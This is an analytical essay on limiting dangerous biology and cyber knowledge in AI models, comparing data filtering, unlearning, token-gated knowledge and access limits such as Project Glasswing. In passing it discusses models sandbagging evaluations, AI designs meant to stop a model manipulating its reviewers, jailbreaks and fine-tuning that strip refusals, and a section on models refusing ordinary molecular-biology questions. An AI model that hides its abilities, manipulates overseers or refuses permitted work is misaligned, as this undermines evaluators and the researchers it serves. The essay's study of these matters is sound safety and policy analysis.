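Evaluators need substitute tasks because nobody should test a model by having it develop a real weapon. One example task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapons development. Passing would show that the model has some relevant ability, but a model that fails might have needed a better prompt or hidden its ability on purpose. Fine-tuning is meant to rule out these possibilities, but Clymer and colleagues say that researchers have a poor understanding of when it works.

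No red team will think of every plan, and people may later build software that lets the same model do more. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the system to fail even much easier versions of the tasks, which would leave a margin of safety. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had a very large margin. As models improve, the margin shrinks and eventually they pass the tasks, which makes the third premise false. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as potentially strong for weak systems but poor at scaling, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

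The argument can suddenly stop holding. In computer security, a safety case based on Claude Opus 4.6's weakness at writing exploits would have been worthless for Mythos Preview a month later.

Removing dangerous knowledge could keep a model from carrying out some harmful plans even as it gets better at reasoning, because better reasoning doesn't necessarily fill gaps in knowledge. Clymer and colleagues rate this approach as highly scalable because some plans require specific facts however capable the system is. For example, some cyberattacks may be impossible without knowing something about the target's operating system. But they rate the approach's maximum strength as moderate at best. Other harmful plans, such as persuading people to help, need no special facts, and removing the skills behind them might damage the model's general reasoning.

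Developers also have to distinguish inability from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", and offers as evidence training that makes the system refuse. That evidence doesn't support the claim, because one obvious modification is to remove the refusals.

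Filtering pretraining data provides a different kind of evidence because it shows how the developer built the model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases for relying on tests of the finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that a plane not crashing in testing is only part of the evidence. They include changing pretraining to limit capabilities related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the decisions that AI safety cases neglect. A developer who has done this can cite both the removed documents and the model's poor results on tests of dangerous knowledge, which together are more convincing than either alone.

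### Released weights cannot be recalled

The case for removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models rests largely on the lack of alternatives. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness arguments, and users can remove both monitoring and refusals from a model they have downloaded. The developer also cannot correct a mistake later, because, as Goemans and colleagues note, people can copy and redistribute an open model, so the developer cannot effectively take it offline. The only protection left inside the model is its inability to do certain things.

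Barriers outside the model remain, such as the difficulty of getting materials. The model must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use, which is much harder to ensure when its weights are open, because people may keep using it indefinitely. Someone could fine-tune it on the missing subject years after its release.

The argument also applies to closed models, though less strongly. A thief who steals the weights of a closed model can do everything to it that a user can do to an open one.

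### Who would miss the knowledge

Advocates of removal also argue that most people would lose nothing by it. Few people need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and those who do could use a separate model.

Suppose a general assistant has 100 million users, and 10,000 of them need dangerous knowledge for their work. If the developer removes that knowledge, 99.99% of users lose nothing they need. The developer can then train a second model on the removed material and offer it to the 10,000 after checking who they are. The developer would also have to monitor only those 10,000 people for misuse of the knowledge, instead of all 100 million.

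However, the share of users affected is a poor measure of the drawbacks. The 10,000 may include people who design vaccines for everyone else, and a second model costs money to build and protect. The argument is fairly convincing for the most hazardous details about pathogens, and proposals to restrict only the most dangerous biological data rely on much the same reasoning. It is much weaker for computer security, because anyone who maintains software may need to recognise its flaws.

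Removing dangerous knowledge from models can reduce risk even if most of it is already public, despite the common objection that this achieves little. Bostrom rejects the general form of that objection because discussing public information can still draw attention to its most dangerous parts. A person may also be unable to find, understand or combine published facts, and a model that does this for them can provide substantial uplift without revealing any secrets.

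Because the knowledge is publicly available, removing it from a model also does less harm. A virologist who gets no answer from the model can look up the original paper, while a novice may not know the paper exists. Removal should therefore hinder novices more than experts, which is roughly what its advocates want.

This reply is weaker when the model can search the web, because even a filtered model can use an answer it finds there. A developer would then have to restrict what the model retrieves as well as what it learns. The reply also does little about a skilled attacker, who can read the paper as easily as the virologist can.

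### Systems ignorant by design

Before large language models existed, some researchers proposed AI systems that would lack knowledge of particular subjects. They were mostly worried about misalignment rather than misuse, so they had different dangerous knowledge in mind.

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI that does not model some part of reality, or models it only in a deliberately crude way. Its main example is a "behaviorist genie" (a genie is an AI that carries out limited tasks on request). According to an entry on Arbital, a website with articles about AI alignment, such a system could understand objects and technology very well but model human minds only in a restricted way. This would make it less able to manipulate its programmers and less likely to simulate people in so much detail that the simulations could suffer.

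The entry suggests two designs. One system would detect when it was starting to model a mind and switch to an approved, simpler kind of model. The other would have a fixed algorithm and a carefully limited set of abilities, and people would approve each new subject. The entry notes that approval by hand could be a problem because the system might try to open a new subject involving people every second. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented that he could imagine the concept becoming relevant one day, but thought this too unlikely to deserve attention while there were more urgent things to think about.

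Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make a case for AI that does not model people. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transport system. People check the design before building anything, but they can only check whether it looks good to them. An AI that knows what people approve of can produce designs that look better than they are.

An AI that knows how to impress reviewers can make their approval much weaker evidence that a design is good, even if the reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the designs an AI might produce are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, they also approve 5% of the bad designs, so an approved design has a 67% chance of being good. If the AI knows how to impress them and they approve half of the bad designs, the chance falls to 17%.

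Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error could turn one into the other. In their toy example, someone gets the sign of the AI's objective wrong, which would be much worse if the objective concerned what people value than if it concerned solving puzzles. The owners of the drug-design software deliberately reversed a sign in this way, and the software began optimizing for toxicity.

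They admit that a system without models of people may be hard to use, since much of what we want from AI depends on what people want. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. They suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated environments would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained language models mostly on text that people wrote instead. Filtering out one branch of virology is a much smaller change than removing everything such text reveals about people.

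### Inferring what is missing

Excluding specific knowledge from an AI is hard because facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. Suppose a house used 900 kilowatt-hours of electricity last month, and the AI knows that the appliances upstairs used 700. To predict the next bill, it has to account for the other 200. It may never represent a freezer in the basement, but that number partly substitutes for one. Rewarding an AI for accurate predictions encourages it to form such substitutes.

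His other example is a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. Its digits add up to nine, so a familiar rule shows that it is divisible by nine. Multiplying 3 by 111 also gives 333. To keep the mathematician ignorant, we would have to damage its arithmetic in several places, and it would then make mistakes about other numbers.

Some facts are harder to recover. Whether 333 is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic, but the combination of a safe in the basement doesn't follow from anything else about the house. Many details in biology are somewhere in between, because general knowledge can suggest how an experiment will turn out, but often somebody has to run it to find out. Exclusion should therefore last longer for details that people had to discover by measurement than for ideas that a good reasoner could work out, though better models will presumably be able to work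 out more.

Yudkowsky allows that a practical exclusion may not have to be perfect. Designers could accept somewhat worse predictions on other subjects, and some remaining knowledge of the excluded one, if the exclusion reduced the danger enough. It is hard to say how much ignorance would be enough for an AI that must not manipulate people. The standard is easier to state for misuse, where the model has to be ignorant enough that an attacker gains little by using it.

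## The case for models that have the knowledge, with limits on its use

A model that knows nothing dangerous is of little use to attackers or to the people trying to stop them. A security engineer, for example, often has to work out what an attacker could do with a flaw before she can tell how urgent the fix is. Advocates of access limits would therefore leave such knowledge in models and control its use.

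The strongest argument for this position is that a developer can remove knowledge only from its own models, so attackers with another source lose nothing. Removing it also affects every user equally, although most users aren't attackers. Suppose 1,000 hospitals and ten criminal gangs use the same model, and the developer removes everything it knows about attacking software. If three of the gangs switch to another model, the hospitals face three well-equipped attackers without comparable help. A developer who limits access instead can give the model to the hospitals and try to keep it from the gangs.

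Limits on use can make a large difference to what people get from the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten simulated attacks. The safeguards that ordinary users face stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the settings for vetted defenders, the safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded. With the settings for vetted organisations that carry out authorised test attacks, nothing in the test was off limits and the model completed 34 attempts. These are Anthropic's own results, and they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against an attacker who is good at disguising requests.

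### Teaching AI to attack in order to defend

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, go further and argue that defenders should deliberately build AI that is good at attacking. Their argument, from February 2026, is roughly this:

1. A shortage of skilled people has limited cyberattacks so far. A sophisticated exploit takes so much expert work that attackers save it for valuable targets and use crude automated tools on everyone else.
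2. AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, make tailored attacks cheap enough to try on thousands of ordinary targets.
3. Safeguards on AI models will not prevent this, because attackers can use open-weight models or develop their own.
4. Defenders therefore need offensive AI too, so that they can predict which flaws attackers will exploit and fix those first.

The second step does not require the agents to be expert hackers. An attack is profitable on average when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. Suppose a successful attack on a small business earns $10,000 and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so an attempt earns $10 on average. An attempt that takes $300 of a person's time would not be worth making, but if an AI agent can make one for $2, the attacker gains an average of $8 per attempt, or $800,000 across 100,000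 businesses.

For the third step, Zhuo and colleagues argue that each safeguard has a weakness. Filtering exploits out of the training data doesn't remove a model's general ability to reason about code, and an agent can look up what was removed. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning defeat refusal training. Filters on a model's answers can miss an attack made up of many steps that are harmless individually. Access controls stop working when a model leaks or someone else builds an equivalent.

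The point about filtering is fairly convincing for computer security. Mythos Preview arrived two months later and supported it, since Anthropic attributed the model's offensive skill to general progress in programming and reasoning. The point doesn't easily apply to facts about pathogens that people had to discover by experiment.

Zhuo and colleagues also consider whether criminals will avoid AI agents because the agents are unreliable. They reply that attackers have often adopted imperfect tools once these lowered costs, and that automating even part of an attack would help them. They concede that AI progress might stall, but think it would be reckless to plan on that.

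The fourth step is the most doubtful. Even if defenders need to understand AI attacks, an enemy could steal a stronger offensive agent. Zhuo and colleagues want developers to test each version's offensive skill and restrict it accordingly, and to run the agents only in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks where every action leaves a record. They would then use the agents' findings to help train other agents that only detect and repair flaws, which developers could release safely. But a range is itself an access control, and they object to access controls because capabilities leak and spread. It also isn't clear how an agent could become excellent at diagnosing flaws while remaining poor at exploiting them, since the two skills are closely related. The proposal probably works best where the product is a patch or a test, which defenders can use without having the agent.

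### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic put a version of this position into practice. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give its model Mythos Preview to selected defenders rather than make it generally available. Its eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access, as did over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

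In June Anthropic added around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. This partly answered the objection that the first partners were mostly large companies that already had good security teams. But in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic puts the number of vulnerable organisations and developers in the millions.

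CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical severity. Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners supplied data.

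The number of flaws fixed is much less clear. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that developers had released over 9,300 patches by October, based on data from 33 organisations. If each patch fixes one flaw, developers have fixed about 7% of all the flaws, or 28% of the serious ones if they fixed only those.

Anthropic's public ledger of findings is less encouraging. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November, with just 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck also found only two cases of real attackers exploiting any of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic. That could mean the flaws are not very useful to attackers, or that defenders dealt with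 them first.

The ledger seems to cover only Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects, and it is probably incomplete even for those, because Anthropic rarely updates it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) treats 217 as the result of the whole project, which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's results for its Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148.

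Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says in TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". He also describes the flaws as finite, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, and Mozilla says that an elite human researcher could have found every one it has seen so far. If that's right, the model mainly sped up work that few experts can do.

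Mozilla has paid staff who know Firefox well, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report before fixing anything. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that having a model report a supposed flaw takes little effort, while discovering that the report is wrong is slow. The maintainers of curl, a common program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner by November. They rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, according to VulnCheck. One well-inspected program may not be typical, but the share of findings confirmed as genuine is far below the 94% that Anthropic claims in its ledger.

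By May, Anthropic was saying that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the main limit on progress. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that outsiders had to take the company's word for too much. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

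### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between the disclosure of a flaw, often together with its fix, and when most users have installed the fix. During the gap, attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong and then attack machines that still run the old version. Developing such an attack used to take skilled people weeks, which gave users some time to update.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could exploit new flaws in hours. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* describes tests on flaws that became public in January and February, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview crashed Microsoft Windows using 18 of 21 flaws in its kernel, or core. It built eight distinct exploits for Windows, the first in 31 minutes and the slowest in about 5.7 hours, at an average cost of roughly $2,000. It also built working exploits from eight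 of 18 Firefox patches. The model failed to produce an exploit for most of these flaws, but an attacker can choose the ones that work.

Defenders can end up exposed for longer even when AI speeds up both sides. Suppose an attacker needs 21 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw and a hospital needs 28 days to install the fix, leaving the hospital exposed for seven days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to six hours and the hospital's to 14 days, the exposure nearly doubles. If AI made both ten times faster, the exposure would fall to 0.7 days. But hospitals have to test updates and sometimes shut systems down to install them, and a better model can't eliminate all of that work.

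Glasswing may even make this problem worse for people who update slowly. Each of the thousands of fixes protects those who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then exploit it on machines that haven't been updated.

### When both sides get stronger

AI could shift the balance between attackers and defenders even if it helps both equally. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, researchers in AI governance, argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in several kinds of conflict, greater investment by both sides first favours the attacker and later favours the defender. For example, two small armies on a long border leave gaps that an invader can use, but if both armies become large enough, the defender can cover the whole border.

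Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the average number left for the attacker to use is

*100 × p × (1 − p).*

If the defender fixes only a tenth of the flaws it finds, the number is 100 × *p* × (1 − 0.1*p*).

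| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws left for the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | If the defender fixes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 82 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 89 |

In the middle column, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. Mozilla's optimism depends on Firefox reaching the bottom of that column. In the last column, better tools keep helping the attacker, because the defender knows about nearly all the flaws but hasn't repaired them. Many small open-source projects may be closer to this case.

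Even at the bottom of the middle column, the attacker has one flaw on average, and may need only one. Developers also keep adding flaws as they write new code. But they can search that code before anyone else sees it, and early access to a better model gives defenders a chance to find flaws first. These advantages are the best argument for restricted access in computer security, because they come from giving the two sides unequal help.

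### Why biology is different

Defence in biology is much slower. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, so an AI that could have designed it instantly would have saved at most two days. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after the company had tested it on thousands of people, and by then more than 1.5 million people had died of the disease.

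An outbreak can spread much faster than that. If infections double every five days and nothing slows them, they grow about a million-fold in 100 days. Real outbreaks do slow down, partly because people change their behaviour, but a vaccine that arrives after a year can still be too late to prevent most of the damage, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time.

Defenders also can't find and repair human weaknesses in advance as Mozilla did with Firefox. A cyber range can show within minutes whether an attack on a copy of a network works. The nearest equivalent for an unknown pathogen would be to make it in a laboratory, which creates the danger defenders want to avoid. Knowledge of pathogens still has many defensive uses, such as detecting outbreaks and developing treatments. But if a model helps an attacker and a defender equally, the attacker is likely to benefit sooner.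 The case for keeping knowledge in models is therefore weaker for the most dangerous parts of biology than for computer security.

### Knowledge that depends on a signal

One reason to keep even hazardous biology in a model is that removing it can damage the model's knowledge of related, useful biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes a method called Token Inoculation, which keeps the hazardous knowledge but trains the model to use it only after an inoculation token, a new token that ordinary users never see.

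The training starts with a finished model and has two stages. In the first stage, the model reads biology papers in which a program has put the token before each sentence that seems hazardous. The program scores each sentence by whether its wording is closer to passages about manipulating organisms or to clinical passages. In the main experiment, the program marks about 40% of the sentences. The model learns to associate the token with hazardous material but never learns to produce the token.

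In the second stage, the model trains on 2,000 questions about hazardous biology and learns to give the hazardous answer when the token comes just before it. The model also trains on versions of 500 of these questions without the token, which it learns to refuse. It trains on ordinary questions too, so that it stays useful for other things. The token is absent when the developer deploys the model, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

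Lee and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training and several kinds of unlearning, including RMU. These are the results for their main model, which has 14 billion parameters. The first two columns come from multiple-choice tests and the last from a test in which the model wrote its own answers.

| Model | Correct on WMDP biology | Correct on general biology, virology and non-science subjects | Benign virology questions refused |
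|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0% |

On WMDP, Token Inoculation scores below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as wrong. It keeps far more of the model's usefulness than ordinary refusal training does. Its advantage over RMU on the multiple-choice tests is smaller, but when the models wrote their own answers to WMDP questions, language-model judges found potentially usable hazardous details in 6.9% of its responses, compared with 13.8% of RMU's and 45% of the original model's.

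The method still refuses nearly a third of the benign virology questions when the model writes its own answers. Correct answers fell only from 34.3% to 29.5%, but a virologist would find the refusals annoying. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the marked answers in training were correct. Runs that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs), but it suggests that hazardous knowledge can help a model distinguish hazardous questions from benign ones.

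A user might try to supply the signal by typing the token into a question. This didn't work in Lee and colleagues' tests, and refusals rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. The token has to be at the start of the model's reply, where the developer's software puts it and users cannot write. Anyone who controls that software or holds the weights can put it there. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who have the weights and say that an open-weight release would need other defences too. If someone stole the model, they would have one that its developer had trained to give hazardous answers when the token is present. The method is therefore suited to closed models whose weights are well protected.

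### Researchers refused ordinary help

Limits on use also affect people with no harmful purpose. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede, September 2026) describes asking several models how a laboratory treatment removes human DNA from clinical samples, which makes the microbes in them easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but its predecessor, Opus 5, and four open-weight models answered. Bede's co-author, a molecular biologist, marked Opus 5's answer at 75% and the open-weight models' answers at between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and its settings.

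This was a single question, and the same person wrote it and marked the answers. But Bede adds that an earlier Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. If that is typical, the safeguards inconvenienced researchers without reliably blocking the topics that matter most.

A developer could reply that mistaken refusals are worth tolerating if they help prevent even one catastrophe. A biologist who gets no answer can rephrase the question or use another model, while answering the wrong person might do harm that can't be undone. The fact that open-weight models can answer a harmless question also doesn't justify giving a dangerous answer.

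Advocates of ignorant models can also use this example. If a model lacks the few dangerous facts, its developer has less reason to apply sensitive filters to all of molecular biology, and researchers might get fewer refusals. This depends on how narrowly a developer can remove knowledge. Advocates of access limits would instead have the developer relax the filters for biologists whose identity and purpose it has checked. That would help researchers at established institutions more than students or amateurs.

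### Tools that also serve censors

The methods for limiting dangerous knowledge are dual-use. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that governments and AI companies can use AI alignment methods for censorship and manipulation. Someone who can filter information about weapons out of training data can also filter out information about a massacre. Refusal training and filters on answers can conceal the same information.

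The methods differ in how hard they are to apply and to get around. Ball and Hackemann rate filtering data before training as the most demanding method, since it requires control of the whole training process, but also the one with the deepest effect. Even a user who gets past a model's refusals, as sometimes happens, cannot get it to recall an event it never learned about. Changing the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot is quick and easy, but more superficial.

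Much of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China, where companies reportedly filter politically sensitive material out of training data. Chinese regulators also reportedly require developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when people wrote to them in Simplified Chinese, apparently because Chinese censorship had shaped the text available for training.

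They don't conclude that researchers should stop working on alignment, because models without safeguards could also do serious harm. They call for independent audits, public tests of what models suppress, and enough competition that users can choose a different model. They also discuss the objection that the risk is exaggerated because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done, and because courts and laws in some democracies restrict what governments and companies can do.

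Another reply in defence of filtering is that stopping research on how to remove virology from a training set would protect few people, since the Chinese examples suggest that censors can already manage without it. The objection also doesn't clearly favour limits on use, because a system that checks users' identities and records their questions could be very useful to a government that wants to know who is asking about a protest. The objection is strongest as an argument for making developers disclose which subjects they have removed or restricted, so that outsiders can notice if the list grows.

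### When an equivalent model is free to download

Access limits work only while attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. This is one of Zhuo and colleagues' main criticisms of such controls, and Anthropic predicted when it announced Glasswing that it would "not be long" before capabilities like those of Mythos Preview spread. Axios reported in June that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level. Finding bugs is easier than exploiting them, as Opus 4.6 showed, so those models couldn't necessarily do as much damage. But once an open-weight model can do both, identity checks on another company's service won't stop the people who use it.

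Advocates of access limits can accept this and still defend them as a way to gain time. As with filtering, a year's delay helps only if defenders use it, and the new model's users will be able to exploit any flaw left unrepaired. A comparable open-weight model would also weaken the case for keeping knowledge out of a model, because a developer gains little by doing so if anyone can download another model that has it. A head start would give less protection in biology, where governments could use the year to improve detection and stockpile protective equipment but could not vaccinate people against a virus that nobody has seen.

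## Whether missing knowledge is what stops attackers

Keeping knowledge out of a model, or away from some of its users, protects people only if attackers would otherwise lack it. Sceptics think that in biology, attackers mostly have it already, because the relevant facts are largely in libraries and on the internet. They also argue that someone who has read those facts still has to get materials, do delicate laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and find a way to release it.

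Suppose a group has a 90% chance of finding the right instructions by itself and a 1% chance of carrying them out. Its overall chance of success is 0.9%. A model that supplies perfect instructions raises this to 1%, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point. Another group has a 1% chance of finding the instructions and a 90% chance of carrying them out. Its overall chance is also 0.9%, but the same model raises it to 90%. Biological attacks are very rare, but they would be equally rare in either case, so we can't infer from their rarity which obstacle matters more.

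Someone can accept much of the sceptics' argument and still worry. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research institute, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack. But her team found that removing safeguards from capable open-weight models was trivial and cheap. She wants obstacles at every stage, including access to information.

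### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the sceptics' argument into a procedure for assessing open-weight models. Marginal risk is the additional risk that a model creates, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. It is close to uplift, but it also takes account of how well society can defend itself. They ask anyone who claims that open-weight models make some kind of misuse worse to do six things:

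1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without these models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that the models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A review of seven published analyses, each of a different kind of misuse, found six of them incomplete: they could still be right, but they hadn't shown that AI added any risk. In biology, for instance, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet.

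The procedure doesn't always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from models that make fake sexual images of real people. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The second assumption seems much less likely to hold since Mythos Preview, although that is a closed model. A correct verdict of low marginal risk can be out of date within two years.

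The answer also depends on what a model is compared with. Suppose developers release ten open-weight models one after another, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last. An assessor who compares each model with its predecessor will see little added risk, but one who compares the tenth with web search alone will see the full ten-point increase. The first comparison is useful for deciding on a single release, and the second for tracking the combined effect of successive releases. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools and models.

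In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that whether a model is safe depends mostly on where and how people use it. A phishing email, which tricks someone into visiting a malicious website, can look just like an ordinary email. The model isn't shown the website, so to reliably refuse to write phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too. Likewise, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general biology, so a model certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as email scanners.

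*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others around it, and that deciding between them takes judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against refusals, because a refusing model has to guess what the user intends. A model that has never learned a dangerous fact doesn't have to guess, but leaving the fact out helps only if it was hard to get elsewhere and the attacker could have used it.

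### Tacit knowledge

Many sceptics think that the main obstacle in biology is tacit knowledge, know-how that people can't fully put into words. A cyclist can't explain balancing well enough for a beginner to ride on the first try. Laboratory work has many skills like this, and a scientist may not even notice that one of her habits makes an experiment work.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that weapons programmes have depended on this know-how more than on documents. A Russian institute designed the Soviet Union's anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work with them.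 Adapting the process to the factory then took another three years of experiments.

Ouagrham-Gormley writes that a team can also have tacit knowledge that lets it do something none of its members could do alone, and that this knowledge tends to vanish when the team breaks up. Secret programmes usually start with little expertise, and the way they organise to avoid detection often makes learning harder. She thinks AI tools may help experts diagnose problems, but a novice can't tell when a model's instructions contain a critical error.

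Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the usual example of a group that failed. It had money, buildings and members with scientific training, and it tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents, but nobody is known to have died in those attacks. The group did make a chemical weapon, and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

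These histories show that money and documents are not enough, but they are weaker evidence about what a good adviser could change. A written protocol can't answer questions, and the Soviet factory made progress once people who could answer them arrived. A model is in between, since it can answer questions but can't stand at the bench and notice a mistake. Aum Shinrikyo also made errors that seem to have come from ignorance. It once released a harmless strain of anthrax bacteria, a mistake a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. And the Soviet Union wanted to mass-produce a reliable weapon, while a terrorist group might settle for much less.

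### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on how much language models help novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly chose 77 of them to have access to language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

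The participants worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, so participants had to work out the method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers had arranged for the companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, to be turned off. The people judging the results didn't know who had used a model.

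Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and did so about six days sooner. That difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

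Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with models. So the models may have helped people get started and get further, even though this didn't lead to more people finishing within eight weeks.

### What so few completions can rule out

With only nine completions among 153 people, the main comparison is very imprecise. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish. Because far fewer did, they later fitted a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks. These are the estimates, where a ratio above 1 means that people with language models did better:

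| What the ratio compares | Success with models ÷ success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core sequence, combined estimate | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical single task, combined estimate | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

(The two upper limits of 2.62 come from different calculations and match by coincidence.)

Hong and colleagues can rule out a dramatic effect, but not a smaller one that would still matter. If models had raised the completion rate to the 40% they planned for, about 31 people in the group with access to models would have finished instead of four. But by their own calculation, a trial with these completion rates had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

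The combined estimates are more precise, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar overall results, but 1.4 still seems to be a plausible guess rather than a measurement.

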